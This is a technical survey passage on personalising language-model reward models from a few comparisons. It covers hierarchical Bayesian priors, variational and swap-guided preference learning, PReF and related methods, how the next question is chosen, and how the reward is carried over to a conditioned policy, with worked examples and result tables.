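Marketing researchers were using hierarchical models of preferences by the 1990s. In conjoint analysis, customers evaluate hypothetical products, and researchers estimate how much each customer values each attribute. These values, called partworths, are weights on known features. Lenk, DeSarbo and colleagues (1996), in *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, studied how to recover the differences between customers from reduced sets of questions. Sawtooth Software, which sells conjoint-analysis software, cites their paper as evidence that the method gives creditable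 estimates for individuals even when there are more parameters than answers. Ordinary regression has no unique solution in that case, but a hierarchical model does, because it combines each customer's answers with a population distribution estimated from all the customers.

Chajewska and Koller, in *Utilities as Random Variables* (2000; posted online in 2013), argued that decision theory should treat a person's utilities as uncertain quantities with a distribution learned from other people. Their example was choosing between two prenatal tests, one of which is more accurate and available earlier in pregnancy but more likely to cause a miscarriage. The problem has 108 outcomes, or 66 after simplification. Interviewers could elicit about ten values an hour, so even the simplified problem would take more than six hours, and practitioners warned that people became less consistent as they tired.

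Chajewska and Koller assumed that the population consists of several types, each with its own Gaussian. Within a type, a person's stated utilities u equal Aw plus random noise of variance σ², where each row of A holds the feature values of one outcome. The most probable weights minimise

‖Aw − u‖² / 2σ² + ½ (w − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − μ)

The left-hand term grows as the weights fit the person's answers less well, and the right-hand term grows as the weights become less typical of the type. PReF's penalty on large weights is a special case of the right-hand term. The solution has an exact formula because the noise and the prior are both Gaussian:

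ŵ = (AᵀA/σ² + Σ⁻¹)⁻¹ (Aᵀu/σ² + Σ⁻¹μ)

They report that a fitted model gives robust estimates from significantly fewer questions. They tested it on synthetic data and a real prenatal diagnosis database. No such formula exists for comparisons, because of the sigmoid.

Bonilla, Guo and Sanner, in *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation* (2010), applied empirical Bayes to comparisons by approximating each posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. Their prior was a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that doesn't need a fixed list of features. It assumes that people with similar characteristics, such as age and region, give similar scores to similar items. They set how much each characteristic matters by maximising the probability of past users' choices. They fitted the model to 50 people at a time from a survey in which 5,000 Japanese people ranked ten kinds of sushi. Its recommendations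 to new people were significantly better than those of the same model with default settings. This comparison isolates the benefit of fitting the prior, but the defaults were arbitrary and may have been easy to beat.

The method requires a new person's characteristics, which many systems don't collect. Houlsby, Huszar and colleagues (2012) combined Gaussian processes with dimensionality reduction, so their model can use choices alone to learn the structure that users share, and can also use personal characteristics when they are available.

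### How variational preference learning works

When a neural network computes the reward, the integral over everything a person might want becomes too expensive to calculate. Poddar and colleagues handle this in variational preference learning (VPL) by training an encoder to estimate each person's posterior. For language, training works as follows:

1. Select up to eight comparisons made by one person.
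2. Use a pretrained language model to turn each prompt and response into a list of numbers.
3. Feed these lists to the encoder, along with which response won each comparison. The encoder outputs a Gaussian, with a mean and a variance for each entry of a latent vector z, which plays the role of the preference parameters.
4. Draw a value of z from this Gaussian.
5. Give z and a response to the decoder, a second network, which outputs the score r(y, z).
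6. Use the scores of two responses to predict another of the person's choices, and adjust both networks to improve the prediction.

The decoder can combine z with the response in any way, so the reward need not be a weighted sum of features. In the objective that Poddar and colleagues maximise, averaged over people and comparisons, D is the set of comparisons given to the encoder, q is the Gaussian it outputs, and p is the prior:

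E_{z ~ q(z|D)} [log σ(r(winner, z) − r(loser, z))] − β · KL(q(z|D) ‖ p(z))

The left-hand part is the usual reward for predicting a choice correctly. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior, and β sets how much this counts. If the prior is a standard normal, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension, an encoder output with means m_j and variances s_j² has a divergence of

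KL = ½ Σ_j (m_j² + s_j² − 1 − log s_j²)

The term is zero when the encoder outputs the prior itself. In one dimension, it is 2.3 for a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The term therefore discourages confident and unusual conclusions about a person unless they improve the predictions. When β is 1, the whole expression is a lower bound on the logarithm of the integral that required too much computation, and the objective is derived from this bound.

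The language experiments use much less of this theory than the method's name suggests. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues also learned the prior's mean and variances, which made training more stable. In the language experiments, they set β to 0.0001 on one dataset and to zero, which removes the prior from training, on the other. The latent vector was also high-dimensional, with 512 entries for the smaller language model and 1,024 for the larger one, though each person it described had answered at most eight questions.

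### The scale of the reward

Comparisons provide little information about the scale of a person's reward. If someone always prefers a to b, a gap of 5 points predicts this choice with 99.3% probability and a gap of 50 points with almost 100%, so the data barely distinguish the two. Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards had vastly different scales for different values of z. This makes it harder to train one policy for everyone, because the people whose rewards happen to be largest dominate training.

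Their remedy replaces the raw score with the average probability that a response would beat others from the dataset:

r̃(y, z) = average over y′ of σ(r(y, z) − r(y′, z))

Suppose one person scores three responses 0, 5 and 10, and another scores them 0, 50 and 100. Averaging over the same three responses gives both people new scores of 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83. The adjustment is a Borda count computed separately for each person, so it preserves their ranking but discards most of the information about how strong each preference is. This may be a small loss, because the raw scores were already an unreliable measure of strength.

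### Results with simulated language users

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on two sets of simulated users. In Pets, two users read sentences about animals. Both like birds best and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other cats to dogs. The other dataset, UltraFeedback-P, contains responses that GPT-4 scored on several criteria, and each user always chooses the response that scored higher on that user's criterion. The two-user version, in which one user cares about helpfulness and the other about honesty, is the one on which a pooled model did no better than chance. The four-user version adds users who care about truthfulness and following instructions, and it leaves out only the pairs on which all four agree. The table shows accuracy with GPT-2, a small language model, and includes the distributional method of Siththaranjan and colleagues.

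| Dataset | Pooled model | Distributional model | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, dogs against cats only | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two users | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four users | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

With the larger Llama 2 model, a single run on the two-user dataset gave 76.4% for VPL and 47.2% for the pooled model.

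These are large gains on an easy version of the problem. In the two-user dataset, the users disagree about every pair, so a single answer is enough to tell them apart. The encoder's questions also came from a fixed list of 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2, so it could learn what each answer indicates about the user. Most of VPL's remaining errors probably come from judging which response is more helpful or honest, since in a separate test with only the honesty user, an ordinary reward model scored 77.0% and VPL scored 77.2%, not much higher than VPL's results with two users. That test also suggests VPL loses little accuracy when everyone has the same preferences.

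Real users make mistakes, so Poddar and colleagues also reversed some of the answers given to the encoder. VPL still beat the other methods with a quarter of the answers reversed, and longer lists of answers made it more resistant to errors. With half reversed, the answers contained no information, and VPL performed like the pooled model. None of these experiments tests whether the encoder can describe a person whose criteria it never saw in training.

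### Posterior collapse

VPL can fail even when people's answers are informative. In posterior collapse, the encoder outputs the same distribution for everyone, or the decoder ignores z. Either way, the system becomes a pooled reward model.

The objective itself encourages this when β is 1. For any encoder, the objective can't exceed the log-probability of the answer when z is drawn from the prior, as it would be for a random member of the population. A pooled model can already predict that person's answer about as well as possible. If two equally common users always disagree, for example, personalisation doesn't improve the objective. A pooled model has a loss of 0.69 per comparison. A perfectly personalised model has no prediction loss, but its encoder must output different distributions for the two users, which adds a penalty of at least 0.69 on average.

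The problem arises because VPL's objective includes the divergence once for every predicted choice. In a hierarchical model, one set of parameters explains all of a person's answers, so the divergence should count only once per person. That is a good reason to set β well below 1, but not to set it to zero, which leaves no prior.

*Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that VPL can collapse even with a tiny β. Kim and Kim retrained VPL on two Llama 3 models with β between 0.0000003 and 0.00003. On the four-user dataset, none of the latent vector's 1,024 dimensions varied noticeably between users in any setting, and VPL's accuracy was about 57%, the same as the pooled model's.

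In the two-user results, between 0% and 91% of the latent dimensions were active, depending on β and the language model, but VPL's accuracy stayed between 62.0% and 62.7%, again no better than the pooled model's. A latent vector can therefore vary between people without improving predictions, so the share of active dimensions alone is not enough to tell whether personalisation works.

With β this small, the divergence can't outweigh a real improvement in prediction, so something else must stop z from becoming useful. Kim and Kim suggest two causes: noisy choices between complex texts are hard to compress into one vector, and the decoder can already predict many choices from the responses alone. If the decoder gets nothing from z, only the divergence still affects the encoder, and even a weak penalty will gradually pull its output towards the prior. They observed this drift during training.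 Their Pets results also fit the idea that a powerful decoder makes collapse more likely, since VPL scored 99.7% with the 3B model but only 75.3% with the 8B model.

Kim and Kim's results don't show that the original VPL experiments collapsed. Poddar and colleagues' model scored about 75% on two users where a pooled model scored 50%, which it couldn't have done without using z. The two datasets share a name but must differ, because a pooled model can't reach 62% if two equally common users disagree on every pair. Kim and Kim's version presumably includes pairs on which the users agree, which leaves less to gain from personalisation. Kim and Kim also didn't test β = 0, the setting Poddar and colleagues used on their version.

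### Swap-guided preference learning

Kim and Kim's remedy starts from an imaginary person who makes the opposite choice in every comparison. Reversing the choices in a successful VPL run flipped the sign of the encoder's mean and left its variance almost unchanged, but in a collapsed run it changed neither. We'd expect the sign change from a weighted sum of features, because multiplying someone's weights by −1 reverses all of their preferences. Swap-guided preference learning (SPL) uses this pattern in three additions to VPL.

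The first is a guidance loss, computed from the encoder's output for the real person and for the imaginary opposite:

½ (1 + cos(m, m_swap)) + η · ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

Here m is the mean, ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The loss is zero when the two means point in opposite directions and the log-variances point in the same direction. An encoder that outputs the same nonzero mean for both people gets a loss of 1. Kim and Kim set η to 0.1 and gave the whole loss a weight of 0.00001.

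SPL then passes the sampled z through two steps of a normalizing flow, a series of reversible transformations that can turn a Gaussian into a skewed or many-peaked distribution. Each step shifts and rescales z:

z_k = shift(z_{k−1}, c_d) + scale(z_{k−1}, c_s) ⊙ z_{k−1}

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The vectors c_d and c_s come from a second encoder output, c, computed for both the real person and the opposite person. c_d is half the difference between the two versions, so it changes sign when the choices reverse, while c_s is half their sum, so it stays the same. The shift therefore depends on the direction of someone's preferences, and the scale depends on everything else about their comparisons.

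The third addition changes the decoder. VPL appends z to the description of a response, while SPL uses z to scale and shift each number in that description. The change is meant to give z a strong influence when the person's preferences are clear and a weak one when they aren't.

The table shows accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Pets | Two users | Four users |
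|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 60.7% | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| VPL | 75.3% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| SPL | 100% | 63.7% | 62.2% |

SPL never collapsed, and its accuracy varied little with β. But it beat the pooled model by only about one point with two users and five points with four. Its lead also shrank when it had fewer comparisons per user. In Kim and Kim's tests of the 3-billion-parameter model on the four-user dataset, SPL led by 4.5 points with up to eight comparisons per user, but by only 1.2 points (58.1% to 56.9%) with two to four. The smaller lead is more relevant because the method is meant to adapt quickly.

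Removing one component at a time shows that the flow matters most. On the larger model, the new decoder and the guidance loss did not help without it, even together. The flow alone reached 59.1% accuracy, and adding either of the other components raised this to about 62%. The guidance loss therefore added almost nothing to the larger model when the other two were present, although removing it from the smaller model lowered accuracy by three points. The new decoder mainly made the model more resistant to errors in the data. When a quarter of the choices were reversed, the smaller model's accuracy hardly changed with the new decoder but fell to 58.1% without it.

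The idea of an opposite person also fits poorly with preferences that almost everyone shares, such as preferring a coherent answer to gibberish. If reversing z always reversed every preference, someone at z = 0, the centre of the prior, would be indifferent between all responses. SPL reduces this problem because its guidance loss applies only to the encoder, so the decoder can still learn shared preferences. Its tests can't measure how well this works, because every simulated user belongs to one of a few known types.

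### What each prior predicts about minorities

The choice of prior matters most for people who differ from the majority. Suppose 80% of people have a weight of 2 on length and the other 20% have a weight of −2. For a pair that differs only in length, someone in the majority chooses the longer response with probability 0.88 and someone in the minority with probability 0.12. The table shows the predicted probability that a new person chooses the longer response under three priors: a standard normal, a Gaussian with the population's true mean (1.2) and variance (2.56), and a mixture of the two types.

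| Prior | Before any answer | After choosing longer once | After choosing shorter once | After choosing shorter twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Fitted Gaussian | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Mixture of two types | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

Before a person answers any questions, the standard normal prior provides no information about their preferences, even for tastes that almost everyone shares. The other two priors favour the majority's preferences, so someone in the minority who never answers a question is treated much as they would be under a pooled model.

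A fitted Gaussian helps the majority but makes predictions somewhat worse for the minority. After one choice of the shorter response, its prediction for a minority member is worse than the standard normal's. This is because the fitted Gaussian puts most of its probability near a mild liking for length, which nobody in this population has, and gives a strong dislike of length low probability. The mixture adapts much faster because one or two answers are enough to identify a person's group.

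The mixture describes this population exactly, but it can't represent someone who doesn't care about length, whereas the estimate under a Gaussian prior would gradually move towards a weight of zero. Chajewska and Koller's model avoids this problem by letting people vary within each type. *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Chen and colleagues, 2017) likewise describes consumers' preferences with a continuous distribution that has several peaks. Fitting such a model still requires evaluators from each group. If a group makes up 2% of the population, there is a 45% chance that forty randomly chosen evaluators include none of its members.

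A standard normal is less restrictive when training also learns the decoder. Any Gaussian vector of weights can be written as w = μ + Lz, where z is standard normal and LLᵀ = Σ. The reward then becomes

w · φ = μ · φ + z · (Lᵀφ)

The term μ · φ is a reward that everyone shares, and Lᵀφ is a new set of features. A decoder that learns both is equivalent to a fitted Gaussian, and a nonlinear decoder can also turn a single Gaussian into several groups. Both decoders work only if the encoder's outputs for the whole population, taken together, resemble the prior. Training does not enforce this when β is zero. A z drawn from the prior for someone who has given no answers may then be unlike any z the decoder was trained on, so a developer would need another way to serve that person, such as a pooled reward model.

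## Estimating a new person's parameters from a few comparisons

Once training has fixed the reward features, a new person's weights are the only unknowns. Bayes' rule combines the Bradley-Terry probability of their answers with the population distribution N(μ, Σ):

log p(w | answers) = [sum over answers of log σ(w · Δ)] − ½ (w − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − μ) + constant

Here Δ is the chosen response's feature scores minus the rejected response's. The part in brackets is ordinary logistic regression. The rest is a penalty for moving away from the population mean, which is steepest in the directions where people differ least. As with plain logistic regression, the function has a single peak.

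In PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues use a simpler penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖². (Their printed formula adds it to the log-likelihood, which must be a slip, since that would favour large weights.) This L2 penalty implies a prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ in every direction. The estimated weights therefore stay at zero in any direction the questions haven't covered, and the system treats the person as indifferent there. A prior centred on μ would treat them as average instead. Developers can implement this prior with standard software by giving every response the average person's score, μ · φ, and penalising only the person's departures from it.

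An L2 penalty may also be too weak to constrain the estimate much. The only penalty weight that Shenfeld and colleagues list is 0.02. If they used it for new people too, it corresponds to a prior variance of 50, which puts a preference weight of 7 only about one standard deviation from zero. Someone with that preference weight would make the same choice 99.9% of the time on a pair that differs by one point.

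In LoRe, Bose and colleagues use no penalty and require only that the weights be non-negative and sum to one. After a single answer, the best fit puts all the weight on the basis function that most favours the chosen response. The estimate moves away from that extreme only with further answers.

### A worked update

How much the system learns from an answer depends on how sharply the log-posterior curves around its peak. The curvature matrix is

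H = Σ⁻¹ + sum over answers of σ′(w · Δ) ΔΔᵀ

where σ′(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)). The inverse of H is approximately the covariance of the posterior. The factor σ′ is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely, 0.105 when one has an 88% chance, and close to zero when the answer is nearly certain. An answer therefore adds most to H when it was hard to predict and the two responses were far apart.

Suppose the prior covers two features, detail and warmth, with mean (1, 0) and variances 0.25 and 1. Most people in this population like detail to a similar degree, but they disagree about warmth. Before the new person answers any comparisons, the diagonal entries of H are 4 and 1, the reciprocals of the variances.

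Suppose the first question offers two equally detailed responses, the first of which is warmer by 2 points, so that Δ = (0, 2). The expected score gap is zero, and the answer could go either way. It adds 0.25 × 2² = 1 to the second entry of H, which cuts the variance of the weight on warmth from 1 to 0.5. If the person chooses the warmer response, the slope of the log-posterior at the prior mean is (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1. A Newton step multiplies this slope by the inverse of H, which moves the weight from 0 to 0.5. (Further steps would settle at 0.52, where the variance is 0.56.)

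Suppose the question is about detail instead, with Δ = (2, 0). The expected score gap is 2, so the system predicts the answer with 88% confidence before asking. The answer adds only 0.105 × 4 = 0.42 to an entry that is already 4, and the variance falls from 0.25 to about 0.23. The weight on detail moves from 1 to 1.05 if the person gives the expected answer, and to 0.60 if they give the other one.

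| Difference between the responses (detail, warmth) | Chance of choosing the first | Variance of detail afterwards | Variance of warmth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| (2, 0) | 88% | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| (2, 2) | 88% | 0.23 | 0.72 |

The last row shows why the two responses in a good question should differ only in the trait being measured. If the warmer response is also more detailed, most people will choose it for its detail, so their choice reveals less about how much they value warmth.

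The best question changes after the first answer. The person probably likes warmth, so the system would have a 73% chance of correctly predicting the answer to another question about warmth alone. If it instead offers a response that is 2 points warmer but 1 point less detailed, the two preferences cancel and both answers are equally likely again.

### Choosing the next question

PReF chooses the pair of responses whose score gap is most uncertain. Shenfeld and colleagues define this uncertainty as the largest error in the predicted gap that the answers so far allow. With their approximation, it is proportional to

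√(Δᵀ H⁻¹ Δ)

This is the standard deviation of the score gap. In the example, it is 2 for the question about warmth and 1 for the question about detail, so the rule chooses warmth. PReF can also write the question itself:

1. Estimate the weights from the answers so far and compute H.
2. Find ν, the eigenvector of H⁻¹ with the largest eigenvalue, which is the unit-length direction of greatest uncertainty.
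3. Take a prompt and generate one response with features close to ½ν and another with features close to −½ν, so that they differ by about ν. An inference-time alignment algorithm does this by steering a language model's output without retraining the model.
4. Ask the person to choose, and repeat.

The first pair is random because the L2 penalty makes every direction equally uncertain. With a learned Σ, even the first question could be about warmth. The generated responses needn't match their targets exactly. The estimate uses their actual features, so a poor match makes the question less informative but doesn't bias the interpretation of the answer.

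PReF's theoretical guarantee is far weaker than its experimental results. Shenfeld and colleagues start from a known confidence region, a set that contains the true weights with high probability. Searching that region is impractical because its definition uses a different curvature matrix for every candidate w. They instead use the matrix at the current estimate for every w, which gives the simple formula above but enlarges the region by a factor they state as e^d, where d is the number of features. This factor is about 400 for the six features they used on PRISM and 3,000 for the eight on Attributes. In the full proof, the exponent also grows as the number of answers increases and as the penalty gets weaker.

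A region that large excludes very little after 15 answers. Enlarging it doesn't change which question PReF chooses, because the factor is the same for every pair. But the bound gives no reason to expect accurate weights from 10 or 20 answers, so the evidence must come from experiments. In simulation, 15 questions chosen by PReF worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Random pairs are an easy baseline to beat, since they include many on which nearly everyone agrees. A fixed list of the questions evaluators disagreed on most would have been a harder test.

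The rule has two weaknesses. First, the direction of greatest uncertainty depends on the scale of the features, which training leaves partly arbitrary. If one feature's scores become ten times larger, the variance of its weight becomes a hundred times smaller, and PReF may select a different question. Choosing from a fixed list of real pairs largely avoids this, because rescaling the features also changes Δ. Second, the rule ignores how predictable the next answer is. If one pair has an expected score gap of 4 with a variance of 2, and another has an expected gap of 0 with a variance of 1.5, PReF selects the first pair, although the system can already predict the answer with about 96% confidence.

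Information gain takes predictability into account. It measures how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about the weights:

information gain = h(average of σ(w · Δ)) − average of h(σ(w · Δ))

The averages are over the current posterior, and h is the entropy of a two-way choice, which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The first part is how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second is how unpredictable it would still be if the system knew the weights. If the person is known to be indifferent between the two options in a pair, both parts are 1 bit and the gain is zero. In the worked example, the question about warmth gains 0.33 bits and the question about detail gains 0.08. Of the two pairs that PReF would rank in the wrong order, the first gains about 0.05 bits and the second 0.18. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which personalises vibration feedback, similarly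 computes the gain from only the mean and variance of the score gap.

For VPL, Poddar and colleagues choose a whole set of questions at once, based on how much information the answers provide about the latent vector z. They draw many random sets of two to eight questions from the training data. For each set, they run the encoder on every possible combination of answers, from 4 for two questions to 256 for eight, and they keep the set with the largest information gain. They do this once, after training, so every new person gets the same questions. Adaptation therefore takes little computation, but later questions can't depend on earlier answers.

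They tested the chosen questions in simulated robot tasks by measuring how well the resulting policy served the user. The main text reports that the policy performed equally well with half as many questions, but the appendix compares about two chosen questions with about eight random ones. They suggest the method could transfer to language models but did not test this. Their calculation treats every combination of answers as equally likely. If nearly everyone agrees on a question, half of its apparent information comes from an answer that almost nobody would give, and the encoder has had little training on that answer.

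Information gain can also guide the choice of questions when the prior isn't Gaussian. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) starts with the probability that the new person resembles each training user. It chooses the pair of screens whose comparison should most reduce uncertainty about the match, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and uses them to weight the training users' data. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) compares every remaining question under either a linear-Gaussian model or a mixture of user types. It asks for the person's preference on one criterion at a time instead of showing two responses. These questions can be more direct, but the person has to be able to say what they want.

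### Refitting the weights or encoding the answers

PReF, LoRe and PAL solve a new optimisation problem for each person, while VPL needs only one pass through its encoder. Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF, VPL and PAL on their simulated Attributes users after 5, 10 and 20 answers.

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
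| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

It isn't clear what these percentages measure. The text describes them as AUC-ROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, but the caption describes them as win rates against the initial model's responses. The error margins suggest, though not conclusively, that the percentages are win rates. The margins range from 1.6 to 2.2 points and are widest for scores near 50%, as expected for a proportion measured over about 2,000 trials. If so, the percentages reflect how well the system generated responses as well as how accurately it estimated the person's parameters.

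With five answers, PReF and VPL perform equally well, within the margin of error. With more answers, PReF improves while VPL levels off at 80%. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that VPL's encoder has trouble using many examples. Bose and colleagues saw a similar problem on other data, where VPL's latent vectors barely changed with more answers while LoRe's accuracy rose steadily.

The difference makes sense in theory. Logistic regression applies the same rule to every answer, and with enough varied questions its estimate approaches the true weights, provided the features can represent the person. An encoder has only learned to summarise lists like those in its training data. But PAL's estimates also barely changed in Bose and colleagues' tests, even though PAL refits its weights. And encoders can keep improving, as VPL did in one of Poddar and colleagues' simulated tasks, where a robot tidied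 objects by material or by function. VPL identified users more accurately as it asked more questions.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, designed an encoder for factorised rewards. Their method, VRF, turns each comparison i into a Gaussian with mean m_i and variance s_i², and then combines them:

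mean = sum of (m_i / s_i²) ÷ sum of (1 / s_i²)

variance = 1 ÷ sum of (1 / s_i²)

Comparisons that the encoder treats as more informative count for more, and the variance falls with every answer. VRF then measures how far this combined Gaussian is from several learned Gaussians, each linked to a basis reward function. A function gets more weight when its Gaussian is closer to the combined one. The weights sum to one, as in LoRe.

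Lee and colleagues tested the methods on simulated PersonalLLM users. In the most diverse setting, accuracy for new people was as follows.

| Method | How it estimates a new person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VRF | Encoder | 95.1% |
| Pooled model | No adaptation | 90.5% |
| PAL | Refitting | 89.3% |
| LoRe | Refitting | 88.6% |
| VPL | Encoder | 86.9% |
| PReF | Refitting | 81.1% |

This contradicts earlier results. PReF scores below VPL, and LoRe scores below the pooled model, which it beat by seven points in Bose and colleagues' version of this test. One difference is that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, whereas Bose and colleagues added one learned matrix to a frozen reward model. The rankings evidently depend on such choices, so none of these tables shows whether refitting or encoding is better.

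PReF reached 94.4% for known evaluators, so its features were good enough, and the 13-point drop came from estimating new people's weights. We'd expect such a drop from a weak penalty centred on zero, although Lee and colleagues didn't test that explanation. They left PReF out of their tests with different numbers of answers because its performance was unstable.

VRF normally penalises estimates that are far from its prior, a set of learned Gaussians. Removing this penalty reduced accuracy for new people from 95.1% to 93.5%, and replacing the learned prior with a standard normal reduced it to 91.4%. On this dataset, a prior with no information about people was therefore worse than no prior. On the other two datasets, accuracy differed by only about half a point between the two changes. Replacing the precision-weighted formula with a simple average made almost no difference on PersonalLLM.

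The clearest advantage of encoders is speed. Lee and colleagues measured 0.2 milliseconds per person for VPL and 0.6 for VRF, compared with 83 to 114 for the methods that refit. For a million people, that is under 10 minutes for VRF and over 30 hours for PReF. These times exclude running the language model on the comparisons, which every method needs. But someone who has just spent several minutes answering questions won't notice a tenth of a second. Refitting with a few Newton steps on eight unknowns should also be much faster than the general-purpose optimisation these times seem to reflect.

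The two approaches can be combined by using an encoder's output as the starting point for refitting, much as some meta-learning methods learn a starting point for the weights.

### Inconsistent answers

Suppose someone prefers the warmer response in one question and the colder one when the question is repeated later. In the worked example, the two answers cancel and the estimated weight on warmth returns to zero, but the variance keeps falling, to 0.33, because each answer adds 1 to the curvature. The estimate that this person doesn't care about warmth therefore becomes more certain.

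This is correct if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, because indifferent people then choose at random. But the person may have been careless, or may want warmth only in some conversations. VRF has the same limitation. Its encoder computes each variance from a single comparison, so a conflict between two answers can't increase the combined variance.

Carelessness is the easier problem to handle. If a fraction ε of answers are coin tosses, the probability of a choice becomes

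(1 − ε) σ(w · Δ) + ε/2

Setting ε to 0.2 roughly halves the influence of the surprising answer about detail on the estimate. Poddar and colleagues showed in a test with reversed answers that an encoder can also tolerate many errors.

Another approach is to find out which answers are unreliable. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* asks people how confident they are in each choice. Their confidence isn't available until they answer, so the system assumes a standard amount of noise when selecting a question. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), on teaching robots, gives each feature in each question its own parameter for how strongly it influences the answer. If someone didn't notice that one of the robot's movements passed closer to a laptop, their choice shouldn't count as evidence that they don't care about the laptop.

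### Informative but unnatural questions

The pair that is most informative in theory may be one that nobody would see in practice. PReF looks for responses at opposite ends of a direction in feature space, and that direction can mix several qualities, so the pair might be a long, rude answer and a short, gushing one. People may dislike both, and their choice would reveal little about ordinary answers unless preferences are still linear at those extremes. The feature scores are also less reliable there because the training data contain few such responses.

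Restricting the questions to real examples avoids this. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) asks clinicians to compare only combinations of outcomes observed in actual patients. But real examples may not isolate the preference in question. If all the warm responses in a collection are also long, no pair from it can separate warmth from length. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) allows questions to come from either a fixed dataset or anywhere in a continuous space.

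Offering more options is a less artificial way to get more information from each question. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) lets people choose the best of K options and generalises the Bradley-Terry formula to cover such choices. A choice among four options can provide up to 2 bits, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two. But people have to read four responses instead of two, so the information gained per minute may increase less than the information gained per question.

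### When to stop asking

Each additional answer helps less than the one before. In the worked example, if every question about warmth added the maximum of 1 to the curvature, the first answer would reduce the variance from 1 to 0.5, but the tenth would reduce it only from 0.10 to 0.09. PReF's results follow the same pattern, with five more answers raising its score by six points and the next ten raising it by two.

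Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to keep asking questions, because some of it doesn't affect what the system does. Suppose the system must choose between two responses that differ only by one point of detail, and it currently favors the more detailed one. A question about detail would provide 0.08 bits of information, but even the surprising answer would leave the weight on detail at about 0.6, which is still positive, so the system would make the same choice. If the responses differ by one point of warmth instead, they have the same expected score before the system asks about warmth. Asking lets it choose better and raises the expected score by about 0.3 points.

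A sensible rule would therefore stop asking questions when the expected improvement in later responses no longer justifies the person's time. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* chooses the most informative questions about the treatment effect the clinicians need to know, rather than about the weights. But it stops after a fixed number of questions, set by how much time the clinicians have. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* also asks a fixed number.

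Asking everyone the same number of questions is easy to plan for, but someone close to the population mean may need only two or three, while someone with unusual tastes may need many more. Early answers from people with unusual tastes tend to be harder to predict, so a system that tracks its prediction errors could use them to decide when to ask more questions.

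## From an adapted reward to adapted behaviour

When the questions end, the system has an estimate of the person's reward, but it still behaves as before. The usual next step is to train a policy on that reward, which could take far more time and computation than asking fewer questions saved. Estimating the weights takes about a tenth of a second even with the slower methods, while reinforcement learning on a language model can occupy many processors for hours. Storing a separate policy for each person is also a problem. The 32 weights of a reward-feature model fit in 128 bytes, but a personal copy of a language model with two billion parameters takes about four gigabytes, or four petabytes for a million people.

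Shenfeld and colleagues consider it infeasible in many cases to have a separate model for each user. A developer also cannot train a policy for every possible person in advance because, as Bose and colleagues point out, there are infinitely many possible weights. Practical methods do the compute-intensive training once, in a way that works for any preference parameters.

### A policy that takes the preference parameters as input

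An ordinary policy chooses an action from the current situation alone. Poddar and colleagues give the policy a second input, the latent vector z from variational preference learning (VPL). They train it on recorded behaviour that comes without rewards:

1. Take a recorded trajectory, such as one route through a maze.
2. Draw a value of z from the prior.
3. Label each step of the trajectory with the reward r(s, z), where s is the robot's situation at that step.
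4. Train the policy on the labelled trajectories with implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that learns from recorded data without trying out new actions.

For a new person, the system draws z from the encoder's output and passes it to the policy, which needs no further training.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on four simulated tasks.

| Task | What the robot does | How the simulated users differ | How the robot chooses |
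|---|---|---|---|
| Maze-Navigation | Moves through a maze to a goal | Two or ten preferred goals | Trained policy |
| Ravens-Manipulation | Picks up a box and places it on a table | Two preferred positions | Trained policy |
| Habitat-Rearrange | Takes a bowl to one of five places in a home | Five or 100 users, who rank the places differently | Highest predicted reward |
| Habitat-Tidy | Puts away kitchen objects | Sorting by material or by function | Highest predicted reward |

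The paper compares VPL with a pooled reward model, two versions of Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional model, and an "oracle" with access to the users' true rewards. It plots the success rates, averaged over five runs, but doesn't give the numbers. In the maze with two goals, VPL came close to the oracle. With ten goals, it still reached the right one more often than the distributional model, which served only one kind of user. In the box task, VPL usually chose the right one of the two positions, while the other methods chose at random.

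Only the maze and box tasks test a conditioned policy. In the Habitat tasks, the robot can already move and carry things, so it only has to choose the option with the highest predicted reward. The box task is easier than it looks because the recorded demonstrations placed the box at one of the two positions at random, so the data already contained suitable behaviour for every user. The policy only had to learn which of these behaviours went with each z.

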